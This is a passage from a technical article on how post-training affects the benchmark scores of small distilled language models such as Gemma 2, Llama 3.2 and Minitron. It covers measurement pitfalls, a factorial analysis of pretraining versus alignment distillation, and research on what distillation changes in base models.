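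*SmolLM2* also reports results for other small models under the same protocol. SmolLM2 1.7B lost 2.6 points on HellaSwag, 8.8 on ARC and 3.2 on PIQA. Its developers describe no teacher in pretraining, but they did post-train it on responses from much larger models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 5.5, 12.3 and 2.9 points on the same tests, and 14.7 on MATH. Llama 3.2 1B's losses on HellaSwag, ARC and PIQA are therefore ordinary for a model of its size. They look unusually small only when compared with the large losses of the GPT-3 era.

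Srivastava and colleagues tested only the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B and only the base version of Minitron 4B, so their results don't show how much capability either model lost in post-training. For Gemma 2 2B, Sreenivas and colleagues provide a partial outside check on Google's scores. They took the base version's scores from published papers and tested the instruct version themselves. Their MMLU scores, 51.3 for the base version and 56.9 for the instruct version, are close to Google's.

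### How the form of a test changes the score

The Gemma team conjectures that its gains arose because instruct models are better at understanding formatted questions, while base models are sensitive to formatting. This could explain the gains without any new knowledge. A benchmark prompt is unlike most documents a base model was trained to continue, while an instruct model was trained on thousands of prompts that require an answer in a particular form.

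Llama 3.2 1B's results on ARC-Challenge support this conjecture. Evaluators commonly score multiple-choice questions in one of two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The lm-evaluation-harness library scores ARC in the cloze format, whereas Meta probably used the multiple-choice format.

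| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.2 1B | Base | Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 32.8 | 59.4 | +26.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 36.0 | 38.0 | +2.0 |

If post-training had taught the model a lot of science, both measurements should have risen substantially. The simplest explanation is that the model became much better at comparing listed options and naming one. That improvement doesn't show that the model kept all its scientific knowledge, let alone gained more.

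Google ran MMLU on Gemma 2 with 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring method and reported the standard deviation of the scores, or their typical distance from the average. This gives a rough idea of how much format matters for Gemma 2.

| Model | MMLU gain | Standard deviation over 12 formats | Gain ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
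| Gemma 2 27B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the 9B and 27B, the gain from post-training is about as large as the typical effect of changing the format. The 2B's gain is larger relative to its spread across formats, but still not decisive. If the base and instruct models did best with different formats, so that format affected their scores independently, the difference between the 2B's two scores would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2.1 = 3.0$ points, and its gain would be only 1.3 times that.

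This is a rough measure, because Google does not state whether it measured the spread on base or instruct models, and any effect a format has equally on both versions cancels out of the difference. The 2B had both the largest spread and the largest MMLU gain, which fits the conjecture, but it also had the most room to improve. The safest conclusion is that post-training did not noticeably lower Gemma 2's MMLU scores. Showing that it made the models more knowledgeable would require comparing both versions across all 12 formats.

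#### Finding the answer in the output

Tests that require a written answer have a further problem, because the scoring software has to find the answer in the model's output. Srivastava and colleagues report two GSM8K scores for each model, one from a strict search for an expected phrase and one from a looser search for a number. Qwen2.5 3B's instruct model scores 11.0% with the strict search and 63.7% with the looser one on the same outputs.

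Software settings can even make a capability gain look like a loss. Srivastava and colleagues' strict GSM8K scores for SmolLM2 1.7B fall from 29.9% for the base model to 0.3% for the instruct model, whereas the model's developers measured a rise from 31.1% to 48.8%. When Srivastava and colleagues had people grade the instruct model's answers to 100 of these problems, the graders marked 43 correct, so the drop was almost certainly a measurement error.

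Gemma 2's scores also vary by source. Google reports 36.6 on MBPP for the 2B instruct model with three worked examples, while Sreenivas and colleagues report 50.4 with none. This 13.8-point gap is more than twice the 6.4-point gain that Google attributes to post-training. Comparing Google's base score with the instruct score from Sreenivas and colleagues would suggest a gain of about 20 points.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that base models sometimes answer a question and then continue with the next one, so the researchers had to tell the software where to stop. They also gave the base models a few worked examples purely to teach the answer format. Evaluators who skip such steps will tend to underestimate the base model, and therefore how much capability post-training removed.

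### Scores near chance leave little to lose

A model that guesses on every MMLU question will get about 25% right. Llama 3.2 1B's base score of 32.2 is not far above that. Harmon and colleagues estimate how much a model knows by assuming that it either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it knows is

$$\frac{ka - 1}{k - 1}.$$

For Llama 3.2 1B, this gives $(4 \times 0.322 - 1)/3$, or 9.6%, as the share of questions answered without guessing. If post-training erased everything the test detected in the base model, the score would fall by only about 7 points, to 25. The same formula gives 36% for Gemma 2 2B, which scores 52.2 and could fall by 27 points.

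Smaller models have even less room to fall on MMLU. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* reports that the base versions of SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million parameters score 25.2 and 25.0 with five worked examples, about the 25 expected from guessing among four options. They have learned something, since they score 43.0 and 56.3 on HellaSwag, which also has four options, but their MMLU scores are already too low to show any forgetting.

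The multiple-choice format is again part of the difficulty. SmolLM2 1.7B scored above chance on multiple-choice MMLU only after the second stage of pretraining, by which point it had processed 8 trillion tokens. Earlier work had found that small models struggle to answer with letters. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that most existing benchmarks are too hard for models of the size it describes, about 0.6 billion parameters, so its developers tracked early pretraining with both multiple-choice and cloze scores.

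The 9.6% estimate may therefore understate how much knowledge Llama 3.2 1B contained before post-training. If the base model had learned many answers but could not match them to letters, some of its 17-point gain on MMLU reflects knowledge it already had, and this could easily hide a real loss. The 3B base model, which scored 58.0, is a better test case, and its gain was much smaller.

### Practice for the test

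Post-training can also raise a score because the training examples resemble the test questions, so a developer can choose which scores will rise. For example, when the SmolLM2 team compared public sets of mathematics instructions, training on MetaMathQA improved GSM8K results and training on NuminaMath-CoT gave good results on MATH, so the team used both.

This makes math and coding results a poor measure of what post-training preserves, especially for the Minitron models, which had a whole fine-tuning stage on these subjects.

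An exact copy of a test question in the training data would be a more serious problem. The Gemma team removed evaluation sets from its pretraining data. For post-training, it describes filtering out personal information, unsafe outputs, mistaken statements about the model's identity and duplicates, but doesn't mention test questions. There is no evidence that Gemma 2's instruction data contained any, but the published description leaves that possibility open. It matters more for comparing base and instruct models than for most other uses of the scores, because it would affect only the instruct models' scores.

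### A higher average can hide forgotten answers

Even with identical prompts and no practice effect, a gain on a test does not mean that the model kept everything it knew. Harmon and colleagues argue that knowledge is not interchangeable: learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the two versions question by question. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that the base model answers correctly and the instruct model gets wrong. Backward transfer, $BT$, is the share that goes from wrong to right. The change in the overall score is only the difference between them:

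$$\text{instruct score} - \text{base score} = BT - F.$$

Gemma 2 2B's published MMLU score rose from 52.2% before post-training to 56.1% after, a net gain of 39 correct answers per 1,000 questions. The scores don't show how many correct answers post-training spoiled, because the gain would be the same if it corrected 39 and spoiled none or corrected 139 and spoiled 100.

Some of those 100 would be lucky guesses that turned unlucky. Harmon and colleagues estimate the number by multiplying the share of questions that the base model guessed correctly by the share that the instruct model got wrong:

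$$\frac{1 - 0.522}{3} \times (1 - 0.561) = 0.070.$$

So luck would account for about 70 of the 100, and the other 30 would be real losses. This estimate assumes that the two versions guess independently. But an instruct model starts from its base model's weights and probably repeats many of its guesses. If so, fewer than 70 come from luck and more than 30 are real. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a "forgotten" answer may still be in the model but be harder to bring out.

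The study applied this method to about 30 pairs of models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 before and after instruction tuning. Forgetting was low to moderate overall but higher for questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved substantially. Larger models forgot less. The comparison included none of the small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 or Minitron models, although Llama 3.1 8B is the parent of both Llama 3.2 models and two Minitrons. If these descendants follow the same pattern, the developers' tests emphasise the subjects where losses are least likely. Anyone can check this for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, because their base and instruct weights are public.

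### Which capabilities have no before-and-after score?

The table below lists the tests for which the developers or either of the two independent teams report scores for both versions. "None" means that none of them reports both scores.

| Capability | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Minitron models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | MMLU | MMLU and ARC-Challenge, with different metrics; more tests for the 1B | MMLU |
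| Coding | MBPP; HumanEval for the 2B, from mixed sources | HumanEval, 1B only | MBPP; HumanEval for two models |
| Mathematics | GSM8K for the 2B, from mixed sources | GSM8K, MATH and MathQA, 1B only | GSM8K, with different prompts |
| Plausible continuations and physical common sense | None | HellaSwag and PIQA, 1B only | None |
| Recalling facts without options | None | None | None |
| Reading comprehension | None | None | None |
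| Retrieval from long documents | None | None; the two tests differ | None |
| Calibration | None | None | None |
| Output diversity | None | None | None |

Google reports DROP scores for its Gemma 2 base models, and Meta reports DROP and a version of SQuAD for its Llama 3.2 base models, but neither gives the corresponding scores for its instruct models. This is unfortunate because Ouyang and colleagues saw some of their largest losses on two reading comprehension benchmarks, SQuADv2 and DROP.

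Factual recall has the same gap, with base scores but no matching instruct scores. The Gemma 2 2B and 9B base models score 60.4 and 76.6 on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, and *SmolLM2* reports 28.1 for the Llama 3.2 1B base model. An instruct score would need careful interpretation, at least for Gemma 2, because its post-training included examples of hedging and refusing. The instruct model may decline to answer a question that its base model would have got right, which would lower its score even though it might still have the fact.

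Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct. Post-training could raise those probabilities to 99% without changing any of the answers, and the model's accuracy on MMLU would stay the same. Output diversity is how much a model's responses vary when a user asks the same question repeatedly. A model that has learned to solve every problem in a single style can still get full marks on GSM8K and HumanEval, even if its base model could have solved each problem in five different styles.

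## Why can the released models not show which distillation is responsible?

Testing whether alignment distillation keeps capability losses small requires two similar models, one with it and one without. None of the three developers has released such a pair. Every small model in these families was pretrained with distillation, and none is known to have been aligned without a teacher model.

| | Direct alignment | Distilled alignment |
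|---|---|---|
| **Plain pretraining** (next-token prediction only) | No model | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| **Distilled pretraining** | No model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Minitron 4B; probably Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and the later Minitrons |

The "probably" is there because Meta and NVIDIA have not disclosed who or what wrote the post-training data for those models. The two models with plain pretraining are larger relatives of the small ones, so they allow only a rough comparison between plain and distilled pretraining. The direct alignment column is empty, so we can't use these families to measure what alignment distillation adds.

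### Separating the two effects

Let $\Delta_{pa}$ be the score change in post-training, the instruct score minus the base score. This is the capability cost with its sign reversed. The subscript $p$ is 1 for distilled pretraining and 0 for plain, and $a$ is 1 for distilled alignment and 0 for direct. The effect of each choice alone, and their interaction, are

$$P = \Delta_{10} - \Delta_{00}, \qquad A = \Delta_{01} - \Delta_{00}, \qquad I = \Delta_{11} - \Delta_{10} - \Delta_{01} + \Delta_{00}.$$

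$P$ is the effect of pretraining distillation when alignment is direct, and $A$ is the effect of alignment distillation when pretraining is plain. $I$ is whatever the combination adds or loses beyond their sum. It follows that

$$\Delta_{11} - \Delta_{00} = P + A + I.$$

In an invented example, a model with plain pretraining and direct alignment loses 3 points. Distilling only the pretraining cuts the loss to 1 point, and so does distilling only the alignment. Distilling both produces a gain of 0.5 points. Then $P = 2$, $A = 2$ and $I = 0.5 + 1 + 1 - 3 = -0.5$, and the total difference of 3.5 points is $2 + 2 - 0.5$. The interaction is negative because the two methods recover some of the same lost points.

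An outsider who sees only the model with both kinds of distillation knows only the +0.5. Many other sets of effects would produce the same number, as these invented cases show:

| Invented case | $\Delta_{00}$ | $\Delta_{10}$ | $\Delta_{01}$ | $\Delta_{11}$ | $P$ | $A$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | −3 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Only alignment distillation helps | −3 | −3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
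| Only pretraining distillation helps | −3 | +0.5 | −3 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| They help only in combination | −3 | −3 | −3 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Neither matters | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last case could happen if a modern post-training recipe does little harm with or without a teacher, or if the benchmark does not detect the harm.

Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B provide rough values for $\Delta_{01}$. Subtracting $\Delta_{01}$ from $\Delta_{11}$ gives $P + I$, the effect of pretraining distillation on models that also have distilled alignment. In the first invented case, this effect is 1.5 points. But $P + I$ is zero both when only alignment distillation helps and when neither kind has an effect, so even a perfect comparison could fail to show which distillation is responsible.

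### Gemma 2 9B against Gemma 2 27B

The best available comparison is between the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. *Gemma 2* describes a single post-training recipe for both, but of the two, only the 9B model was pretrained with distillation.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | 9B minus 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Distilled | Plain | |
| Change on MMLU | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Change on MBPP | +6.8 | +4.8 | +2.0 |
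| Parameters, including embeddings | 9.2 billion | 27.2 billion | |
| Pretraining tokens | 8 trillion | 13 trillion | |
| Tokens per parameter | 866 | 477 | |

At face value, pretraining distillation made no difference to the change in exam knowledge and added 2 points to the gain in coding. The 27B result shows that a model with no teacher in pretraining can go through this post-training recipe without a measured loss on either test, but not that a 9B or 2B model could do the same.

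The most obvious problem is that the models differ in size. If small models lose more in post-training, as Bai and colleagues found, the 27B had an advantage that could hide a benefit of distillation in the 9B. For instance, if size were worth 2 points to the 27B and distillation 2 points to the 9B, their score changes would be equal.

The amount of training also differs. The 27B model was trained on more text in total, but the 9B was trained on almost twice as much per parameter. It isn't clear which measure matters more for how easily post-training disturbs a model, so there is no simple way to correct for the difference.

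The 27B also had fewer failures left to fix, because its base version already solved 62.6% of the MBPP problems, against 52.4% for the 9B. Post-training reduced the 27B's failures by 12.8% and the 9B's by 14.3%. If the 27B had started from the 9B's score and fixed the same 12.8%, it would have gained 6.1 points, and the 2-point difference between the two models' gains would have shrunk to 0.7. On MMLU, post-training reduced the 27B's errors by 4.0%, slightly more than the 9B's 3.5%.

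Adjusting for the baseline doesn't fully solve the problem, because pretraining distillation is meant to raise the base score. Let $B_0$ and $B_1$ be the base scores after plain and distilled pretraining, and let $S_{00}$ and $S_{10}$ be the corresponding instruct scores after direct alignment. Then

$$P = (S_{10} - S_{00}) - (B_1 - B_0).$$

If distillation raised the base score by 7 points and the instruct score by 5, $P$ would be −2. Distillation would appear to worsen the effect of post-training on the score, even though it had improved the model at both stages. Measuring the effect of alignment distillation on a fixed base model avoids this problem, because the base score cancels and only the two instruct scores remain.

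The coding difference is also small enough to be chance. Google's MBPP scores for Gemma 2 are all multiples of 0.2, which fits the standard test set of 500 problems, so 2 points is 10 problems. If post-training broke none of the solutions that already worked, and the two models' gains were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The error would be larger if post-training broke some solutions while fixing others.

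Gemma 2 2B, like the 9B, had both distilled pretraining and distilled alignment, but it gained 3.9 points on MMLU while the 9B gained 1.0. This 2.9-point difference between two models with the same treatments is larger than the difference between the 9B and 27B on either test.

### Llama 3.1 8B and the models made from it

Llama 3.1 8B, the parent of both small Llama 3.2 models and two of the Minitrons, was pretrained without distillation but aligned with it. Its MMLU score rose 2.7 points in post-training, from 66.7 to 69.4, according to the model card that NVIDIA hosts. The table compares this gain with the score changes of the model's four descendants, all of which were pretrained with distillation.

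| Model | Change on MMLU | Difference from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +17.1 | +14.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +5.4 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, depth | +2.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, width | −0.6 | −3.3 |

If each difference measured the effect of pretraining distillation, that effect would range from a large benefit to a moderate harm. The Minitron results would look even worse using the base score of 65.3 that Sreenivas and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, because the parent's gain would then be 4.1 points.

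The released models differ in too many ways to show which distillation is responsible. Chance is a lesser problem, since MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Among the three models that Meta post-trained, the gain shrinks as the base score rises. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B had the same parent and the same two teachers, yet their gains differ by 11.7 points. Both had pretraining distillation, so it can't explain the difference, but much of it could be due to the 1B's base score, which is close to guessing.

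The gap is smaller but remains when the gains are expressed as a share of the base model's errors. Post-training removed 25% of the 1B's errors, 13% of the 3B's and 8% of the 8B's. Some of this could reflect how quickly a small model learns to answer in the expected format.

The Minitron comparison is also flawed because NVIDIA aligned the two 4B models with its own data and methods, while Meta aligned Llama 3.1 8B. A difference between either 4B model and the 8B model could therefore come from pretraining, pruning or alignment.

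Meta divides the work between pretraining and post-training differently even across its own models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports extending the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, to 128,000 tokens at the end of pretraining. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Meta describes doing this in post-training.

Developers can also move training for a particular benchmark between pretraining and post-training. Meta's researchers tried adding the GSM8K training problems to the final phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero. This improved Llama 3 8B's score on the GSM8K validation set by 24.0%, but the 405B model barely benefited. They left such training sets out of the released models. A developer who included them would raise the base model's score and probably shrink the gain from post-training, without changing how much the model forgets.

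### Each treatment is a bundle

In the two-by-two table, each kind of distillation is a single choice, but in the released models each came with other changes that could themselves affect the capability loss.

| Ingredient | Models | How it could affect the measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited weights | Llama 3.2 and all Minitrons | The student starts with much of what its parent learned |
| New retraining text | Later Minitrons | The base model gains some abilities and loses others before post-training |
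| Much larger reward model | Gemma 2 | It may judge responses more accurately than a small one |
| Model averaging | Gemma 2 and the Llama 3.1 recipe | It can cancel part of the change from fine-tuning |
| Data chosen to protect or improve particular skills | Gemma 2, the Llama 3.1 recipe and later Minitrons | It can prevent a loss or hide one |

#### Inherited weights

Muralidharan and colleagues partly separated the effect of inherited weights from that of distillation by training a 4-billion-parameter model in three ways with equal compute. The distilled version saw fewer tokens because running the teacher also takes compute.

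| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Next-token prediction | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Pruned from Nemotron-4 15B | Next-token prediction | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from Nemotron-4 15B | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |

Almost all of the improvement on HellaSwag came from the inherited weights, while almost all of the improvement on MMLU appeared when the researchers added distillation. But both models without distillation scored near chance on MMLU, so a small benefit from the inherited weights would not have shown up there.

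This experiment also lacks a model trained from random weights with distillation, so the 13-point gain on MMLU could come from distillation alone or depend on inherited weights. Sreenivas and colleagues did train such a model when they developed MN-Minitron 8B, and found that pruning gave a much better starting point. However, their comparison leaves out random weights with next-token prediction, and it tracks training loss instead of benchmark scores. The two experiments use different models and measures, so their results can't be combined to fill the gaps.

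Neither team post-trained the alternative versions, so both results cover only base models and do not show whether inherited weights or distillation made the models harder to damage.

#### Reward models and averaging

Gemma 2's alignment distillation combined teacher-written responses, teacher probabilities on the student's own text, and scores from a large reward model. If the combination reduced the capability loss, any of the three could be responsible. The reward model also makes the 9B and 27B harder to compare, because they may have learned from different models even if the recipe was the same. The reward model's size scales with the student's, so the 27B's reward model would have about 270 billion parameters, three times as many as the 9B's.

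Model averaging needs no teacher. Suppose two fine-tuning runs start from the same weights, $\theta_0$, and end at $\theta_0 + d_1$ and $\theta_0 + d_2$. Their average is

$$\theta_0 + \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}.$$

If the two runs change the weights by equal amounts in unrelated directions, their average is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, as far from the starting weights as either run. Averaging keeps the changes that both runs share and halves those found in only one. It could plausibly keep what the runs learned about being an assistant and remove some of the accidental damage, although distance in weights is not the same as lost capability. Developers could average runs equally well after direct alignment.

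#### Choice of data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows how much the choice of fine-tuning examples can matter. Fine-tuning only on short texts made the model lose much of the long-document ability it had gained in pretraining. Making long examples 0.1% of the mix gave the best balance between short- and long-document test results. Earlier versions of Llama 3 generated those examples, so the fix did not require a larger teacher. An outsider who saw only the final scores might have credited the preserved ability to distillation.

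### A possible interaction: the familiar teacher

The two kinds of distillation might also help more together than the sum of their separate effects. A student that learned to match a teacher in pretraining may already assign high probability to that teacher's responses, and so change less when a developer fine-tunes it on them. None of the three developers reports testing this hypothesis.

The mathematics of fine-tuning makes the idea plausible. Suppose the teacher writes a response by drawing each token from its own distribution $q$, and the student assigns probabilities $p$. The student's average next-token loss at one position is

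$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the fixed part due to the teacher's own uncertainty. The left-hand side is the pretraining distillation loss. Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses therefore has, on average, the same target as matching its probabilities, but on assistant responses instead of ordinary text. A student that already matches the teacher on such text has little left to learn.

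In this version of the tea example, the teacher writes the sentence in a response. The "familiar" student represents one that learned from this teacher in pretraining, and its probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Teacher | Unfamiliar student | Familiar student |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| KL divergence from teacher to student | | 0.121 | 0.002 |

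The unfamiliar student is the one from the original example, so on average fine-tuning pushes its logits by the same 0.1 to 0.2 as distillation did. For the familiar student, fine-tuning on average raises the logit for "cup" by 0.02, lowers the one for "car" by 0.02, and leaves the one for "mug" unchanged.

Individual training examples can still move the familiar student a lot. If the teacher writes "cup", the push on that logit is 0.42, close to the 0.5 for the unfamiliar student. These pushes mostly cancel, but only when training includes many similar examples in which the teacher sometimes writes "mug" or "car". A short fine-tuning run might therefore show less benefit than the averages suggest.

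The averages also apply only if the developer trains on typical teacher responses. In rejection sampling, the developer keeps only the highest-scoring responses, which the teacher may rarely produce. A student that matches its teacher on web pages also may not match it in conversation, particularly if the pretraining teacher was a base model and an instruct model wrote the responses. In that case, the student might already predict the facts and vocabulary well, but not the assistant's manner. That could be an advantage, because fine-tuning would mostly change the manner, as intended.

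If the hypothesis is right, the familiar-teacher effect would push the interaction $I$ upwards by adding more to the benefit of alignment distillation after distilled pretraining than after plain pretraining. The total interaction could still be negative, as in the invented example, if each kind of distillation alone would prevent most of the same losses. A negative $I$ would therefore not rule out the effect.

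The effect should be strongest when the same model is the teacher at both stages, and none of the released models is known to have been trained that way. Minitron 4B appears to have had different teachers at the two stages, and the developers of the other instruct models have not named the teachers for both stages.

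## What does distillation change before post-training begins?

Distillation usually produces a better base model from the same amount of text, but the improvement is uneven. Distilled models often reason better, and some do much better when given several attempts at a problem. They can be worse at copying information from a prompt and, if distillation starts late in pretraining, at recalling facts. These differences affect the measured capability loss from post-training, because that loss is calculated from the base model's score.

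Most controlled comparisons test only the base model. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) put a plain base model and distilled ones through the same post-training and scored each model before and after. The distilled models lost less factual recall than the plain one, but lost as much or more on several other tests.

### How much better is a distilled base model?

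The Gemma team trained two 2B models on 500 billion tokens each. The one distilled from a 7B teacher averaged 67.7 on the team's benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the one trained from scratch by next-token prediction.

Both versions were trained on the same number of tokens, but the distilled one took far more computation. Training the student takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 12 billion operations per token, and running the teacher adds another 14 billion. With the same computation, plain training could have covered about 1.1 trillion tokens. The 7.4-point gain is therefore for equal tokens, and the gain for equal computation must be smaller.

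Muralidharan and colleagues' equal-compute test of a pruned 4B Minitron model still showed a large advantage for distillation on MMLU, but almost none on HellaSwag.

To test which teachers help, Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text, then used each one to distil a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens. The baseline, trained without a teacher, used the same data, data order and random seed, so only the teacher's signal differed. For each teacher they tried six values of $\alpha$, the weight on the distillation loss, and reported the best result. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the baseline on 15 benchmarks.

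| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

These gains are percentages of the baseline's average score of 40.1%, so the largest is about 1.7 points. Two teachers produced that gain, a 1.7B model trained on 300 billion tokens and an 8B model trained on only 30 billion. The largest, longest-trained teacher produced a 2.8% gain. Even a teacher the same size as the student and trained on as many tokens improved the student's score by 1.5%.

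The smallest gains may be partly luck, because choosing the best of six settings tends to raise a noisy score. The decline with the strongest teachers is more convincing, because it also appears in the student's predictions of unfamiliar kinds of text. On that measure, the 8B teacher's benefit fell from 8.9% to 7.2% as the teacher's training grew from 100 billion to 300 billion tokens.

A very large teacher therefore doesn't guarantee a much better base model. Lu and Liu's 0.7B student gained 2.7% from a 3.8B teacher but 1.9% from an 8B teacher, which was about 11 times its size and the largest gap they tested. Llama 3.2 1B learned from teachers roughly 8 and 70 times its size, so the larger gap is well outside the range they tested.

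A better base model can also raise the measured cost without making the assistant any worse, because post-training has less left to add.

### When does ordinary training catch up?

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that distillation loses its advantage if training continues for long enough. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the student's next-token loss on held-out text. In shortened form it is

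$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses, $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor $g$ depends on $L_T$ and on the loss the student would reach by plain training. The other symbols are fitted constants.

As the student gets larger and trains for longer, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. An imperfect teacher therefore limits what the student can learn. Plain training has no such limit and, with enough text, can find the best solution possible for a model of that size. It catches up with distillation sooner for small models than for large ones.

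Training a teacher also uses computation that could go toward training the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer must train a teacher for only one student, using all the computation to train the student without distillation gives a lower loss. Meta and NVIDIA already had their teachers, so this was less of a concern for them.

*Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) argues that comparisons need not always count the teacher's computation, because developers can run the teacher on cheaper hardware or save its logits while training it. The paper also predicts that a shortage of data will limit training more than a shortage of computation. In its experiment, a 1B model distilled from Llama 3.1 8B on 125 billion tokens averaged 31.2 across 14 scores, while a model trained without distillation on twice as much text averaged 30.0. This result doesn't contradict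 Busbridge and colleagues, because by the same arithmetic as before, equal computation, including the teacher's, would have let the undistilled model train on almost four times as much text as the distilled one.

Gemma 2 2B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, four times as many as in the Gemma team's experiment and about four times as many as in the longest run in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. By the end of training, its advantage over a model trained without distillation may have been well below 7.4 points. Its size is unknown because the Gemma team reports no 2B model trained for that long without distillation.

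Two models with the same loss could differ in their abilities. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found much the same for text like the training data, but not for unfamiliar text or benchmark questions.

### Several attempts at a problem

Researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, to measure the range of solutions it can produce. Goyal and colleagues' distilled model improved more than the plain one when each was allowed 16 attempts. Training for the distilled model in this table put 90% of the weight on the teacher's probabilities.

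| Test | Attempts | Plain, 125 billion tokens | Distilled, 125 billion tokens | Plain, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| | 16 | 23.4 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| MATH | 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| | 16 | 10.8 | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| MBPP | 1 | 7.9 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| | 16 | 31.6 | 40.9 | 39.6 |

A model can be worse than another on its first attempt but better when both get several attempts. Suppose answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%. A model that always gives A is right 60% of the time, however many attempts it gets. A model that picks A or B at random with equal probability is right only 50% of the time on its first attempt, but 75% of the time within two attempts and almost always within 16.

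Goyal and colleagues explain the benefit with a bigram model, in which the next token depends only on the current one. A table with one row per token describes the whole language, and each row gives the probabilities for the next token. Some rows allow only a few continuations, while others allow almost any token.

A plain model has to learn each row by counting examples. If $p$ different tokens can follow, then after $n$ examples the expected total error in the row is at most

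$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}.$$

This formula requires 400 examples to guarantee an expected error of 0.1 or less for a row with 4 possible continuations, and 5,000 for a row with 50. A distilled student receives the teacher's whole row each time the token appears, so in principle it needs only one example. Distillation therefore saves the most examples on varied rows. When the researchers trained small transformers on such data, distillation sped up learning of the varied rows and made no difference to the predictable ones.

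A distilled base model may therefore have more diversity to lose in post-training, and single-attempt benchmarks don't measure that loss. Goyal and colleagues post-trained some of their models on reasoning examples from a teacher. On GSM8K and MATH, models with more distillation in pretraining still improved more with repeated attempts, so at least part of the benefit survived post-training.

Distillation does not always help. In *Let the Data Decide*, Yuan, Li and Xu (2026) continued training the same checkpoint on the same 100 billion tokens, once with a teacher and once without. The model trained without a teacher solved 60.8% of the MATH-500 competition problems within 16 attempts, while the distilled model solved 30.9%. The model trained without a teacher also scored higher on HumanEval, at 77.9% compared with 72.4%.

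The checkpoint had scored 30.0% on MATH-500, so distillation barely changed its score. Yuan and colleagues had made this checkpoint from a much larger model through three rounds of pruning and distillation, using 1.4 trillion tokens. It may have had little left to learn from a closely related teacher, which could explain why the results differ from Goyal and colleagues' results, but the researchers did not test this directly.

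### Copying from the prompt

Goyal and colleagues also found that distillation can weaken a model's ability to use information in its prompt. They trained an 8B teacher on 1 trillion tokens, then trained 1B students with and without distillation on up to the same 1 trillion tokens. With less data, the distilled students were better at using information in the prompt. After training on all of the teacher's data, they did worse than the other students on two of three kinds of test: finding facts scattered through a long text, and answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. They still did better on ordinary questions about a passage.

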